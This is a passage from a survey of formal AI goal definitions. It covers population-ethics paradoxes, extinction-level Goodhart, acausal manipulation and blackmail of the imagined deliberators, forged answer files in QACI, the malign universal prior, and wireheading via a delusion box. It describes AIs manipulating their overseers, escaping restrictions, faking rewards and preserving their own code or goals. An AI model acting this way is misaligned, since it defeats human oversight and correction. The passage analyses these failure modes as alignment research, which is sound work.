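All of this takes for granted that there is a correct ranking for the definition to approximate. Eckersley doubts this, because philosophers have proved that some strong intuitions about populations contradict one another. His simplest example comes from the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius and rests on four conditions. With invented numbers for well-being, the argument runs as follows:

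1. Start with a thousand people at 100. Raise them to 101 and add a million people at 1, whose lives are barely worth living. Nobody has lost anything and the newcomers have lives worth living, so the world has not become worse.
2. Put everyone at 2 instead. A thousand people lose a lot, but a million gain and everyone is now equal. If the crowd is large enough, this world is at least as good as the unequal one.
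3. Raise everyone to 3. Everyone is better off, so this world is better.
4. The original thousand people at 100 are at least as good as any population at 3, because no number of barely worthwhile lives beats a very happy population.

Following the comparisons once around the circle makes the world of people at 3 better than itself. A utility function cannot reproduce this, since it would have to score that world higher than itself. Any formal goal that scores every world must therefore break at least one of the conditions, and a strong maximiser may bring about a case where it does. For example, a goal of maximising total well-being can favour an enormous crowd of people whose lives are barely worth living. People might feel that the AI had exploited the definition, even though it followed the definition correctly.

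Eckersley argues that value learning does not avoid the problem, because supervisors who compare worlds two at a time have the same conflicting intuitions. If the learned goal is a utility function, it must also violate at least one of the conditions.

People might give up one of the conditions after enough thought. The philosopher Michael Huemer, for example, defends the enormous crowd. Eckersley thinks it is irresponsible to build any such choice into an AI while uncertainty is high and people disagree. This objection is weaker against Christiano's definition, which leaves the choice to centuries of deliberation, than against a formula that programmers write today. But the deliberator must still return a number, and some people will find the result repugnant.

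Eckersley proposes instead giving the AI explicit uncertainty about which of two worlds is better. Some conflict with intuition remains, because every consistent ranking breaks at least one of the four conditions in the circle. The probabilities of breaking each condition therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one condition has a probability of 1/4 or more of being broken. For a circle of k conditions, this lower bound is 1/k.

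When the AI is uncertain which option is best, it might do nothing, ask people, or choose at random among the options that are likely enough to be best. Eckersley thinks none of these rules is ideal. He conjectures that powerful agents whose objectives are open-ended and certain will almost always disempower others. He suggests that agents with uncertain objectives will do so only when others probably threaten a wide range of objectives. He proves neither conjecture, and both matter more to safety than the theorem about populations.

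### From bad outcomes to extinction

An AI that misranks policies or populations would not necessarily kill everyone. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) state the more extreme hypothesis that virtually any goal specification, pursued to the extreme, will result in human extinction. They call this the weak version of Extinction-level Goodhart's Law because it describes only the limit of extreme optimisation and does not predict that anyone will reach that limit. They take no position on whether the hypothesis is true.

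One argument is that attempts to specify human values will be imperfect, since concepts like "being alive" are hard to express in terms of fundamental physics. An AI with an imperfect goal would have a reason to disrupt its surroundings, because it could use almost anything as a resource. People depend on those surroundings, and on their bodies, to survive. According to the same argument, restrictions on the AI will eventually fail, since it could act through people, build successors, dismantle the restrictions, or do something its designers did not foresee.

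Kovarik and colleagues then list what a formal model needs to test this argument. It cannot simply contain two actions called "help" and "harm", because the argument starts from the premise that such concepts are hard to define. The agent must be able to modify or dismantle almost anything in the modelled world, and some outcomes must represent human extinction. The model also needs at least one way for the AI to escape restrictions, such as other agents, copies of itself, or physical laws that its designer did not know. Finally, somebody must have tried to make the model reasonably accurate.

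By these standards, neither the table of winning plans nor the cleaning robot can test the extreme claim, because neither example includes people or anything to take apart. Both support the general idea that optimisation can defeat a measure, but the step from there to extinction rests on informal argument.

To prove a theorem, experts would also have to find near-optimal strategies in the model and show that they are near-optimal. They can do this for simple decision problems and some variants of poker, but not for a simulation of the real world. Each feature that makes a model informative tends to make it harder to solve. Kovarik and colleagues therefore raise the possibility that current scientific methods cannot detect the danger even if it is real.

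### Influence on the imagined deliberator

Christiano's AI tries to raise a number that depends on what an imagined person concludes. In 2012 one commenter on his proposal argued that the AI might lead this person to return a definition that is easy to maximise. The person exists only in mathematics, so the AI can't send her a signal. It could influence her only acausally, through her prediction or simulation of it. The commenter came to consider this a strong argument against indirect normativity, whatever the imagined people are supposed to return.

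For example, she might be choosing between a demanding definition, which gives a high score only to a healthy world, and an easy one, which gives a high score to almost anything. If she expects the AI to achieve nothing under the demanding definition but to produce a fairly healthy world under the easy one, she may settle for the easy one. An AI that knows she reasons this way has a motive to achieve nothing under the demanding definition.

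This can work only if she predicts the AI in enough detail that its choices affect the prediction, and lets her conclusion depend on that prediction. The AI must also choose its actions partly for their effect on predictions of it. An agent that counts only the physical consequences of its actions would not do this, but one that follows updateless decision theory would, because it picks the policy that works best across all the places where somebody computes or predicts its choice. The participants in the 2012 discussion had updateless agents in mind.

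The reply to the commenter was that the deliberation should keep the AI out by taking no input, returning its result blindly, and never simulating the AI that will maximise the result. On this view, the ban on simulating that AI adds no new problem, since the deliberators should not run any other dangerous AI either.

The reply depends on the idea that the AI is supposed to control the number but not the people who decide how to calculate it. If the deliberator writes her formula for scoring worlds without predicting which world the AI will bring about, the AI can raise the number only by changing the world.

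But the deliberators might later decide to reason about the AI after all. They have centuries to think and vast computing power, and may come to see the rule against simulating the AI as a precaution they no longer need. They would also have a good reason to drop the rule, because it deprives them of their best check for mistakes even as it protects them from the AI's influence. If they could work out what the AI would do under a draft of the definition, they might notice that it would fill warehouses with smiling figurines, and write a better draft.

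They could perhaps study maximisers in general instead of this particular AI, so that its individual choices would influence them less. This would be harder in QACI, because the identifying data would probably give the person answering the question the AI's own code to study.

Nobody in the exchange worked out a complete case in which the influence succeeds, and whether it could succeed depends on unsettled questions about how an advanced AI would make decisions. But the defence depends entirely on whether the deliberators simulate the AI, which Christiano's definition leaves up to them.

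### Threats against the deliberators

In 2013 a critic wrote on LessWrong that there was another serious argument against Christiano's approach, and that Christiano had heard it and agreed it was serious. The critic did not publish the argument because it involved "basilisks", which the forum did not allow people to discuss. The forum used this name for ideas in which merely thinking about a powerful agent exposes a person to its threats. Readers who knew both Christiano's approach and basilisks were supposed to be able to work out the argument in about five minutes.

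This argument is reconstructed from the hints and replies, and the original may have been different. The deliberators in Christiano's definition can think about many possible agents. One of these might be committed to doing something terrible unless the deliberators return a goal that serves it. If they understand the agent well enough to take its threat seriously, they may give in. Their conclusion determines the goal of a powerful AI, so the agent would then gain control of that AI without interacting with anyone.

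Suppose the deliberators would lose 10 by giving in to such a threat and 100 if it were carried out, while the other agent would lose 1 by carrying it out. If the deliberators compare only their own losses, they give in, and an agent that expects this has a reason to threaten them. If the agent expects them to refuse whatever happens, it has no reason to make a threat, because it could gain nothing and might lose 1. But the agent may have committed itself to the threat regardless of how they respond, in which case they lose 100 by refusing. Each side would therefore prefer to commit first.

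According to one reply, blackmail could let a distant attacker take over an AI whose designers had not prepared it for such threats, but the problem is not special to indirect normativity. Any AI that responds to predictions in the way described above would face it. An AI that considers only physical consequences would face it too if it met agents that could make credible commitments. The remedy would be an equilibrium without blackmail, in which no agent gains by making threats. Nobody knew how to describe one at the time, though researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute were working on it.

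Another participant doubted that there was a sharp line between blackmail and ordinary bargaining with a stronger party. On this view, the sensible course would be to avoid strong opponents until one had learned to bargain well. The deliberators could work this out as easily as the people on the forum, and would have far more time. The participant thought it more plausible that the AI evaluating the definition would use a bad decision theory, lose bargaining games, and in effect abandon the goal before the deliberators had any influence.

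This reply has some force, since people who think for centuries should notice a problem that forum readers could spot in five minutes. But they may spot a threat and still be unable to resist it, and the more carefully they study the threatening agent, the more they expose themselves to it. A similar problem arises under an ordinary bargaining rule in Thomas Cederborg's objection to CEV, where 1% of people extract concessions by threatening to create hell. Either kind of definition needs to specify which demands count as threats and how to treat them.

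The 2013 argument never appeared in full, so critics could not examine its steps, and Christiano's reported agreement is only weak evidence for it. The reconstruction identifies an open problem in decision theory that would also affect Christiano's definition, but it does not prove that the deliberators would give in.

### Power without understanding

An AI must understand its goal very well to influence its deliberators. An AI could also become powerful while understanding its goal too poorly, and this risk was one of Christiano's two reasons for replacing his 2012 definition.

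Predicting markets, persuading officials and designing machines require knowledge of the actual world, so an AI could learn to do them without learning anything about what an imagined deliberator would conclude.

The AI might then gather resources, which are useful for most goals, and wait until it understands its own goal. Or it might treat every plan as equally good and choose between them based on trivial differences in its estimates, much like Soares's diamond machine after it loses the concept of an atom. Even an AI that waited would be dangerous in the meantime, because it would not know which uses of its power people would find intolerable.

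Christiano proposed the newer definition in 2021 at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which he founded. It consists of questions that a power-seeking AI should be able to answer. Some require easy predictions about people's behaviour, and others concern what will happen in the world, which the AI needs to predict anyway to gain power. The AI does not have to derive complicated mathematical facts about a person in an imaginary setting.

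One critic objected that the last person in ARC's chain might live in a future that the AI considers very unlikely. The AI needs to predict only the likely futures to gain power, so it might know little about what this person would do. Christiano answered that each person should delegate to people who closely resemble those who will actually exist in the world the AI brings about. The AI could reason about these people in general terms without having to predict their exact words.

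The critic also asked how a person in the distant future could advise someone in the present, since she would be busy with her own life. If somebody copied her mind into a virtual room and explained the question to the copy, the copy would know it was in an artificial setting, which was part of the trouble with the 2012 definition. Christiano's solution was to ask people only what they want for their own future.

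This can still give the AI a reason to act well today. Suppose that in one possible future the AI gathers few resources, and decades later it cannot provide a cure for a disease when people ask for one. They report that it failed to do what they wanted, so that future and the plan that led to it get low scores. In another future, the AI gathers enough resources early on, and people get the cure. The AI can compare these futures even if nobody in them knows that their answers determine what it does now.

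This only works if people report failures honestly, but they may keep quiet about a past mistake to protect their own existence. More generally, if people rate a possible future highly because they see signs that it is their own, a future with a useless AI may score as well as one with a helpful AI. The AI then loses its incentive to gather resources for them. Christiano did not see how to restore this incentive while keeping people's judgements separate from the AI's actions, a separation that removes the AI's motive to manipulate them.

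He thought many other definitions of values had even worse problems of this kind, and that some proposals seem to avoid them only because they are vague about what "values" means. ARC's definition is probably easier for a capable AI to understand, but these people's answers may be no more reliable than the imagined deliberator's.

### Leaving the final goal open

A 2026 proposal responds to such difficulties by giving up the search for a final morality for an AI to maximise. The AI would instead protect the conditions under which people can go on discovering what is good. According to the proposal, these conditions may be much easier to specify than goodness itself, just as people could describe the scientific method long before they had mastered any science.

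Under the proposal, people would do their own moral reflection, for as long as it takes, and might never arrive at a single answer. Under CEV, the AI would instead simulate humanity's moral development and adopt the result. While people reflect, the proposal would have the AI enforce certain constraints. It would avoid irreversible changes, keep a record of how and why its values change, and let people reverse changes that turned out to be mistakes. No agent, including the AI, could punish others except through agreed legal channels. People would also keep enough freedom to experiment with ways of life that seem pointless to everyone else.

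Within these limits, the AI would hold a probability distribution over moral theories and change it as little as new evidence requires. This maximum-entropy rule means the AI assumes no more than the evidence supports. Eckersley had already recommended uncertain objectives, but as a way to choose between conflicting intuitions. Here the uncertainty also gives the AI a reason to keep future moral choices open.

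An AI could also exploit averaging over theories. Suppose a theory with a probability of 0.001 assigns a bizarre act a value of 1,000,000, while a theory with a probability of 0.999 assigns it −100. The average is 1,000 − 99.9, or about 900, so the improbable theory determines the result. If the AI first rescales every theory to run from −1 to 1, and the act is best under the first theory and worst under the second, the average is 0.001 − 0.999 = −0.998. But rescaling doesn't stop someone from adding many slightly different copies of one theory to outweigh the rest. The proposed remedy is to penalise complicated theories and discount ones that closely resemble each other.

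Ordinary averaging would also favour an act with a 51% chance of great good and a 49% chance of equally great suffering. The proposal calls for more caution, especially about irreversible acts, and perhaps a limited number of vetoes for minority theories. It does not specify the exact decision rule.

A small error in a definition of this kind can do less harm, because people can discover and correct it later. But the constraints need precise definitions too, and an AI that enforces them could exploit those definitions. "Irreversible" and "manipulation" may be no easier to define than the concepts that Kovarik and colleagues describe as hard to express in physics. Almost every act is irreversible in some respect, so somebody has to decide which irreversible changes matter.

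The AI might also control what it learns by showing people only the arguments and experiences that lead them to values it finds convenient, and then updating on their sincere opinions. The author wants a rule against manipulation, independent checks on the evidence, and a barrier between the AI's planning and the process that updates its values. The barrier would have to withstand wireheading, and the author admits that it would be hard to build.

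## Forged copies and simulations that could capture a definition

QACI takes its scores from the answer a person would have stored if a question file had contained a different question. The definition must first find the right files inside a mathematical model of the universe. It identifies them only by a description, so anyone who makes a file that fits the description equally well can replace the person's answer with their own.

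The forger could be the AI that the definition governs. Leake, in *an Evangelion dialogue explaining the QACI alignment plan*, expects that an AI able to question a living user would manipulate the user, or the interface between them, until it got the answer that made its job easiest. QACI avoids this by using a question and answer from before the AI's launch. But the definition searches for the answer in the future of an altered world, and people in that world may also launch a powerful AI, whether the same one or a rival. That AI would have a reason to fill its part of the universe with fake answer files that favor its own goals.

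### How QACI tries to exclude forgeries

The files that identify our world are very large (Leake imagines several gigabytes), so an accidental match is very unlikely. Even a random 100-bit string has only about one chance in 10³⁰ of matching a given string. A program could contain the whole file and so appear to find it in any world, but it would then be several gigabytes long, and long programs get very little weight. The file's size doesn't prevent forgery, though, because a forger who has the file can copy it.

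A copy usually comes later than its original, so Leake and Persson have each pair of locating programs count only the matches that are closest in time. Suppose a person stores an answer a week after the question, and twenty years later an AI writes a million forgeries. If all matches counted equally, the real answer would have about a millionth of the weight. Under this rule, a pair of programs that finds all of these files counts only the person's answer.

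This assumes that no forger is at work during that week, and Leake lists the launch of a hostile superintelligence in that time as an unsolved problem. The rule also applies to each pair of programs separately, so a pair that misses the real file but works on a forgery will still select the forgery. Leake only hopes that people's answers will outweigh the later ones overall.

QACI also penalises slow programs, because a program with enough running time might do something much more elaborate than read a laptop's memory, such as compute the file it is supposed to find. Leake divides a pair's weight by its running time, so a pair that takes a billion steps gets a thousandth of the weight of an equally simple pair that takes a million. This assumes that honest extraction is fast, although an honest program has to work on the state of a whole universe. The penalty is also fairly mild, since a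 program that is ten bits shorter starts with 1,024 times the weight, enough to offset running a thousand times as long.

Answers also need a signature, because the definition cannot specify in advance what an answer will contain. Without one, the definition would pick out whichever strings are easiest to find. Leake suggests attaching a long cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint, computed from the answer and from information closely tied to our world.

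The AI is supposed to be unable to compute these signatures, and Leake and Persson also require that computing one take longer than an honest locating program could feasibly run. They assume such a function exists but do not construct one. Denying the AI a quantum computer would restrict only the AI the engineers build. A rival with a quantum computer could sign forgeries as easily as people can sign real answers.

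Some wrong matches will get through anyway. Leake worries less about accidental matches than forged ones, because the accidental scores may average out. Suppose the real answer has 30% of the weight and gives action A a score of 0.9 and action B a score of 0.2. If the other 70% belongs to accidental matches that give every action about 0.5, A still wins, with 0.27 + 0.35 = 0.62 against 0.06 + 0.35 = 0.41 for B. If the 70% belongs to a forger who gives A a score of 0 and B a score of 1, B wins with 0.06 + 0.70 = 0.76 against 0.27 for A. Leake hopes that the people answering the question will come up with a good decision theory for dealing with forgers, and that a bargaining rule can resist threats.

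### Files inside somebody else's simulation

An alien superintelligence could simulate Earth in enough detail to include the question file, and then control everything that happens next, including the answer. QACI considers all possible starting states of the universe, so it would search the alien's universe along with ours. The rule about closeness in time may not help, because the alien can supply its answer as soon as the altered question appears.

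Leake and Persson considered whether asking for a utility function, instead of a score for each action, would let the AI discount such cases. An AI in a hijacked simulation can't steer much of the future, so its choices there would count for little. Leake and Persson did not know how to arrange this and doubted it would help much.

An alien might not need to know what the file contains. Under the many-worlds interpretation of quantum physics, every outcome of a random quantum event occurs in some branch of the universe. An alien that filled its memory with quantum-random bits would therefore produce every possible file of that length, each in a different branch. Each branch would have very little weight, and Leake asks people who know more physics to work out whether this is enough to capture the definition. Leake also suggests tying the question's location to the AI's own action, but it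 is unclear whether that would stop a simulator who can also copy the AI.

### Reasoning beings inside the universal prior

Anyone who relies on the universal prior faces a similar danger. In 2016 Christiano argued that this prior is "malign", meaning that some of its programs contain reasoning beings who would shape its predictions for their own ends. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) sets out the argument step by step.

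Xu begins with the fact that the shortest program for a job may do it indirectly. One example is a version of the programming language Python in which people have to type every letter and digit ten times, except inside quotation marks. Python's "exec" command runs any program inside quotation marks, so typing "exec" the tedious way and quoting the ordinary program would be much shorter than typing it all out. If the tedious language had safety features that ordinary Python lacks, nearly all short programs would bypass them.

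Suppose somebody uses the prior to predict what a person will type next. One program simulates the person and the room, and another simulates the whole Earth. A third simulates the universe from its beginning, and may be shorter because the universe started out simpler than the Earth is now. Each must also include instructions for picking out the typing. A fourth simulates a different universe whose inhabitants simulate ours, and reads the typing from a place where they have recorded it. If that universe has simpler laws, this program could be the shortest. It would take an enormous amount of computation, but the prior ignores running time.

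Very simple laws might be enough to produce such inhabitants. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. He estimates that the rules, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, and an instruction for reading data would together take about 16 bytes, with a plausible range of 10 to 1,000. The starting pattern is the weakest part of this estimate, since Xu is guessing that an eight-by-eight block of cells would work.

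By comparison, he thinks that observations showing somebody using the prior for an important decision would contain at least a megabyte of information. Any program that fits these observations has to be about that long. If describing a universe with inhabitants takes only 1,000 bytes, almost the whole megabyte is left for picking out a universe whose inhabitants want to influence this decision.

The inhabitants could discover that their universe is simple and therefore has weight in the prior. They could then look for places from which a short program would read data. For example, one program in the prior simulates our universe and, every hour from the year 2100, prints 1 if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and 0 if there isn't. People could change that program's output by moving iron. The program is long, so it has hardly any weight, but a civilisation that fully understood its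 own physics could find much simpler channels. It could send accurate predictions through them until an important decision came up, and then send whatever would lead to the decision it wanted.

Suppose the program containing this civilisation is ten bits shorter than the intended one, and both have predicted the data perfectly so far. The shorter program has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times the weight. If these were the only candidates left, the prior would give the civilisation's prediction a probability of 1,024/1,025, or about 99.9%. A false prediction would eliminate the civilisation's program, but somebody may already have acted on that prediction.

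The civilisation may have a much bigger advantage than ten bits. It only needs to predict well where somebody makes an important decision using a version of the prior that favours its universe. Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses such a version, and that one decision in a thousand is important. By ignoring all other cases, the civilisation could give these cases between a billion and a trillion times more weight, an advantage of 30 to 40 bits.

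Xu argues that a program that predicts well and then turns on its users need not be longer than one that just predicts well, because nobody has to write the turn into the program. The program contains only simple laws, and the civilisation that arises from them chooses its own strategy. Civilisations with different values might not cancel out each other's influence, because the simplest one may have most of the weight. Even if a hundred rivals had equal weight, each could act with a probability of 1%, so that they seldom interfered with each other.

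Penalising running time might help, because a civilisation needs a long time to evolve, understand its physics and simulate others, but a universe's inhabitants could still influence the prior if they were very fast. People could also let precise details of history determine which version of the prior they use. Distant simulators would then have to reproduce that history to know which version to target. If everyone refused to use the prior, simulators would gain nothing by influencing it, but this fails if the inhabitants of even a few universes use it.

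The argument applies to values as well as predictions. Xu mentions Christiano's suggestion that humanity, if desperate enough, could use the prior to construct a utility function to control the entire future. Many simulated civilisations would want to influence a decision that important, so Xu expects the resulting function to represent the values of one of their universes. It might contain some human values if the civilisations trade with one another.

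A reviewer of Xu's essay thinks the danger arises for any agent that prefers simple explanations, can reason about distant civilisations, and treats its hypotheses as explanations of its own observations, not only for one that uses the universal prior. Such an agent has to explain why it sees the world from one particular place. A simple explanation is that somebody is simulating important decision-makers, because a simulator would choose that place. On this view, penalising slow programs would not remove the danger, since a powerful agent still needs some preference for simple explanations.

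### A simulator that changes what an AI values

A forum discussion applied this argument to value learning by imagining a superintelligence called Mu that has a strong incentive to simulate an AI. If the AI realises this, it may conclude that it is probably inside one of Mu's simulations.

This need not matter to an AI that already knows its utility function. Suppose it assigns a 99% probability to being in a simulation, where the right choice is worth 1, and a 1% probability to being outside, where the right choice is worth 1,000,000. The simulation contributes 0.99 to the expected utility at stake and the outside case contributes 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000, so the AI should act as if it were outside.

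A value learner cannot rely on this calculation, because it does not yet know how valuable different outcomes are. Mu can fill its simulation with "mumans", beings that look like people but have Mu's values. An AI that thinks it is probably in the simulation will then conclude that the people it is watching are probably mumans.

Dewey's formula weights each candidate utility function by its probability given what the AI has observed. If Mu's values have a probability of 0.99 and human values 0.01, a plan worth 80 to Mu and nothing to people scores 79.2. A plan worth 80 to people and nothing to Mu scores only 0.8, so the AI would choose the plan that serves Mu even if it were in the real world.

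One participant replied that Mu can tamper only with the AIs it simulates. An AI outside the simulation has real people to learn from, so it should recover their values as long as it does not act on the hypothesis that it is simulated. Mu can influence that AI only if the AI lets its beliefs about Mu affect its choices.

The participant accepted the answer that a formal goal has to define which hypotheses to ignore, and that it is unclear how to write such a definition. For example, ruling out every world that contains a simulation would be too crude, because the real world may contain simulations too.

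The same reply came up in the comments on Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (2025). Simulators have a reason to manipulate an agent's beliefs only if the agent would then act on those beliefs, so an agent that refuses to may never become a target. An opponent answered that the agent needs a model of its situation before it can apply any decision theory, and that this model comes from the prior. On this view, the agent would treat a hypothesis that serves the simulators like any other belief about how the world works.

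### Could simulated beings control the output?

In 2021 a critic of Christiano's argument objected that the simulated beings would not know how to influence the prior. In the standard mathematical picture, a program's working memory is separate from its output, and the beings live in the working memory, where they cannot see the output. For every program that outputs a 1 when some event happens in their universe, an equally long program contains the same universe and outputs a 0 for that event.

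The critic imagined a program with 80 output instructions, each of which could print 0, print 1 or do nothing. That gives 3⁸⁰, or about 10³⁸, ways of turning the same universe into output. The beings would have almost no evidence about which one is right, so intelligence would hardly improve their guesses.

Christiano answered that the intended program has the same problem. A program that reads one particular camera on Earth also needs exactly the right output instructions, so swapping 0 and 1 spoils its predictions too. But the civilisation can write its message in many places at once, including places that a short program is likely to read. For illustration, he supposed that a fraction 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ of output rules read a given camera and a fraction 2⁻⁶⁰⁰ read the most energetic events in the universe. A message in those events would then have 2⁴⁰⁰ times the weight of the camera's data.

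The critic proposed a different competitor, a short program that searches possible worlds for data that matter to decision-makers and predicts those data. It would concentrate on the same cases as the civilisation but contain nobody who planned to deceive its users. The critic estimated what the civilisation's strategy would cost in bits:

| What has to happen | Estimated cost in bits |
|---|---|
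| A civilisation with goals emerges | 18 |
| The program has printed nothing before then | 18 |
| The civilisation guesses correctly how to control the output | 40 |
| It decides to imitate data that matter to decision-makers | 15 |
| It decides to make a false prediction later | 5 |
| Total | 96 |

The critic put the direct program at 30 bits. It would then be 66 bits shorter and have about 7 × 10¹⁹ times the weight, so the civilisation would hardly affect the prediction. These numbers were very rough, and the estimate just for guessing how to control the output ranged from 18 to 150 bits. Christiano thought that for any program that searches for important data, there would be a simpler one that searches for messages a civilisation could build. He and the critic did not reach agreement.

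A 2024 objection is that beings inside a program might be able to influence the universal prior but not predict how it is used. No program can compute the prior, so they cannot compute it or exactly simulate anyone who uses it. They could simulate people who use a practical approximation, but they might be unable to influence that approximation. It would favour fast programs, and a program that has to simulate a whole universe, including all its irrelevant galaxies, is extremely slow.

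Self-reference makes this harder. If the beings simulate a predictor that simulates their own universe, the copy of their universe always runs behind the original. By the time they see the predictor read a message from that copy, the moment to send the message may be far in their past.

One reply was that steering a process takes less understanding than running it. An expert on a government panel of ten can guess how officials choose whom to trust, and exploit this, without building a second government. The critic answered that a small departure from an ideal model can change the result completely. When air flows past a wing, for example, friction matters mainly in a thin layer near the surface, but leaving that layer out of a model makes the predicted forces on the wing badly wrong.

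This objection applies only partly to a goal written as mathematics. Such a goal can refer to the universal prior itself, so it doesn't favor fast programs unless its designers add that preference, as Leake and Persson do. But the simulated beings would still have to predict what the definition selects, and could do so only approximately.

Wyeth had been sceptical of Christiano's argument for another reason: if good reasoning suggests that we might be in a simulation, a prior that gives serious weight to that possibility is not making a mistake. Wyeth became more sympathetic after concluding that the prior does make a mistake, because it does not account for being run on a computer inside the universe it is predicting.

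The prior does not favor data from a decision-making machine over data from inside a star or a cloud of dust. The intended program therefore needs bits to specify a planet with life and a machine that makes decisions. Simulators would care only about decision-makers, so a program that contains the simulators needs no extra bits for much of this information.

Wyeth quotes a comparison by Wei Dai, who first proposed updateless decision theory. In it, the simulators' universe has the same laws of physics as ours but different starting conditions. To describe the real Earth, a program needs the laws, our starting conditions and a pointer to the Earth. To describe a simulated Earth, it needs the laws, the simulators' starting conditions and a pointer to one simulation. These descriptions may be about equally long, so each simulation could have about the same weight as the real Earth. If so, and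 the simulators run a trillion simulations, the real Earth has only about a trillionth of the total weight.

However, the simulators' program must also specify when they intervene. Only a limited number of moments have short descriptions, so Wyeth expects likely interventions to become rare. A predictor that keeps observing nothing strange should eventually learn that it is not in such a simulation. This could take many years, and the possibility of intervention might affect important decisions in the meantime.

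The argument also requires a simple universe that produces intelligent life fairly early and has plenty of computing power. Its inhabitants must care strongly about influencing other mathematically possible universes, and they may have to coordinate with rivals they cannot easily reason about. The predictor must be able to reason about the inhabitants. Wyeth finds no obvious logical flaw in the argument but guesses that the prior is probably not malign in practice. He is also unsure whether the question matters for AI alignment.

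A commenter on Wyeth's post suggested avoiding the problem of computability by considering only programs below a fixed length that finish within a fixed time. The total prediction error then still has a limit, which depends on the length of the best such program. Another commenter objected that a program with goals of its own could still predict correctly for as long as it chose before making a false prediction. If the best program is a million bits long, the limit allows many small errors, but it also allows a program to predict perfectly until the prediction that determines an AI's goal and then get that one wrong.

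## Proofs about agents that can change their goals or steer what they learn

Forgers and simulators would corrupt an AI's goal from outside. An AI that can act on its own computer could also change its own goal or steer the evidence it learns that goal from. Researchers have proved several theorems about which agents would have a reason to do either. The agents in these theorems always find the action that is best by their own calculation, which no real machine does.

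In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that any sufficiently intelligent agent tends to protect its goal from change, because it judges every option by the goal it has now. Suppose a chess-playing machine considers changing its goal to collecting stamps. It can predict that its future self would neglect chess, so the change scores badly under its current goal, even though it would score well under the new one.

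In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Bill Hibbard states a version of this argument as a proposition. He proves that an agent will not modify itself if it makes only those changes that strictly increase the value it expects. He notes that this agrees with earlier work by Jürgen Schmidhuber, who designed the Gödel machine. A Gödel machine can rewrite any part of its own code, including its utility function, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful according to its current utility function.

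However, an agent that leaves its utility function unchanged can still get a high score without doing anything useful, if the function depends on observations that the agent controls.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011) study this in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* with an imaginary device called the delusion box. Everything the agent sees passes through the box first, and the agent writes the program the box runs. The program initially passes observations on unchanged. Ring and Orseau ask what four agents modelled on AIXI would do with the box.

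Their reinforcement-learning agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation, so it can program the box to show a reward of 1 every time. Let p be the probability it assigns to the box existing, and r the average reward it expects from honest work if the box exists. Using the box is worth at least p × 1. Honest work is worth at most p × r + (1 − p) × 1, even if the agent would get a perfect reward in a world without a box. Using the box is therefore better once

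p > 1 / (2 − r).

If honest work yields 0.5 on average, the agent uses the box by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists. If honest work yields 0.9, the agent may wait until it is about 91% sure.

The goal-seeking agent succeeds when its observations match a certain pattern, and each step of delay halves the value of success. Suppose it could fake the pattern in three steps but would need ten to reach the goal in the world. Faking is better once p exceeds 2³⁻¹⁰, or 1/128. The prediction-seeking agent gets a point for every observation it predicts correctly, so it also uses the box, which can supply an endless row of zeros.

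The knowledge-seeking agent is the only one that does not consistently use the box. It looks for observations that rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as possible, and it learns nothing from the box's output because it wrote the box's program. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) adds two conditions. The agent must be unable to predict the environment, and the box must be unable to produce random observations with equal probability, because a box that tossed fair coins could keep producing observations the agent can't predict.

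Ring and Orseau present these results as "statements" with "arguments" because most of them are not rigorous theorems. Their result for the knowledge-seeking agent is about a version that already knows its environment, and they only expect the learning version to behave similarly. They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for a general AI. This is little help to anyone who wants an AI to maximise a definition of human values, because that agent's utility function rewards knowledge instead.

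The box becomes more dangerous when the environment can also alter the agent's code. Once a reinforcement-learning agent gives itself a perfect reward, the only remaining threat is that something might stop it. Ring and Orseau consider a special case where the environment can replace the agent with a simpleton that sets every reward to 0. The best reinforcement-learning agent then behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to preserve its original code. A goal-seeking agent might likewise make itself safe before using the box, by hiding, removing threats or negotiating.

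Protecting the utility function does not help against the box, and Ring and Orseau note that even a Gödel machine would use it. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses a function d to describe how the original reward becomes the reward the agent observes. In an honest state d changes nothing, but in a fully deluded state it returns the same number whatever the original reward was, so the observed number carries no information about value.

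### Scoring a model of the world

Hibbard addressed the delusion box by defining utility over the agent's learned model of the world. Suppose an agent wants a patient to recover and considers programming the box to show a healthy patient. An accurate model includes both the box and the patient behind it, so it predicts that the patient will still be ill, and the plan gives the agent no utility. By Hibbard's proposition, the agent will also not replace this utility function with one that rewards the delusion.

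All this depends on the model being accurate. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard replies that an inaccurate model causes serious failures much simpler than wireheading. If he mistook a pistol on the table for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself in the head while trying to dry his hair. He is right that every agent needs a decent model, but an agent that scores its model must also build it from observations, which somebody may have corrupted before the agent knows enough to notice.

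### Three ways to value a change of goal

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) works out when Omohundro's argument holds. Each action in its model has one part that affects the world and another that selects the utility function the agent will use from the next step on. The agent can make any such change at any time, which overstates what a real machine could do. In a second version of the model, the agent selects its future policy directly.

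Whether the agent uses this freedom depends on how it calculates the value of a plan. Let t be the present step, u_k the utility function that the agent has at step k, and h_k the history up to and including step k. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 gives later steps less weight. Everitt and colleagues compare three kinds of value function:

- A hedonistic agent maximises the expected value of Σ γ^(k−t) × u_(k+1)(h_k). It scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then.
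- An ignorant agent maximises the expected value of Σ γ^(k−t) × u_t(h_k). It scores the whole future with its present utility function, but predicts that future as if its present policy would go on choosing its actions.
- A realistic agent maximises the same sum as the ignorant agent, but predicts its future actions from the policies it would really have after the change.

Their example is a chess-playing agent that types its moves into a text interface. Because of a bug in the interface, a certain command replaces the agent's utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent plays one game per step and wins 60% of its games, but would win only 5% if its utility function no longer rewarded winning. With γ = 0.9, scoring 1 in every game forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

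| Agent | Value of keeping its goal | Value of typing the command | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Types the command |
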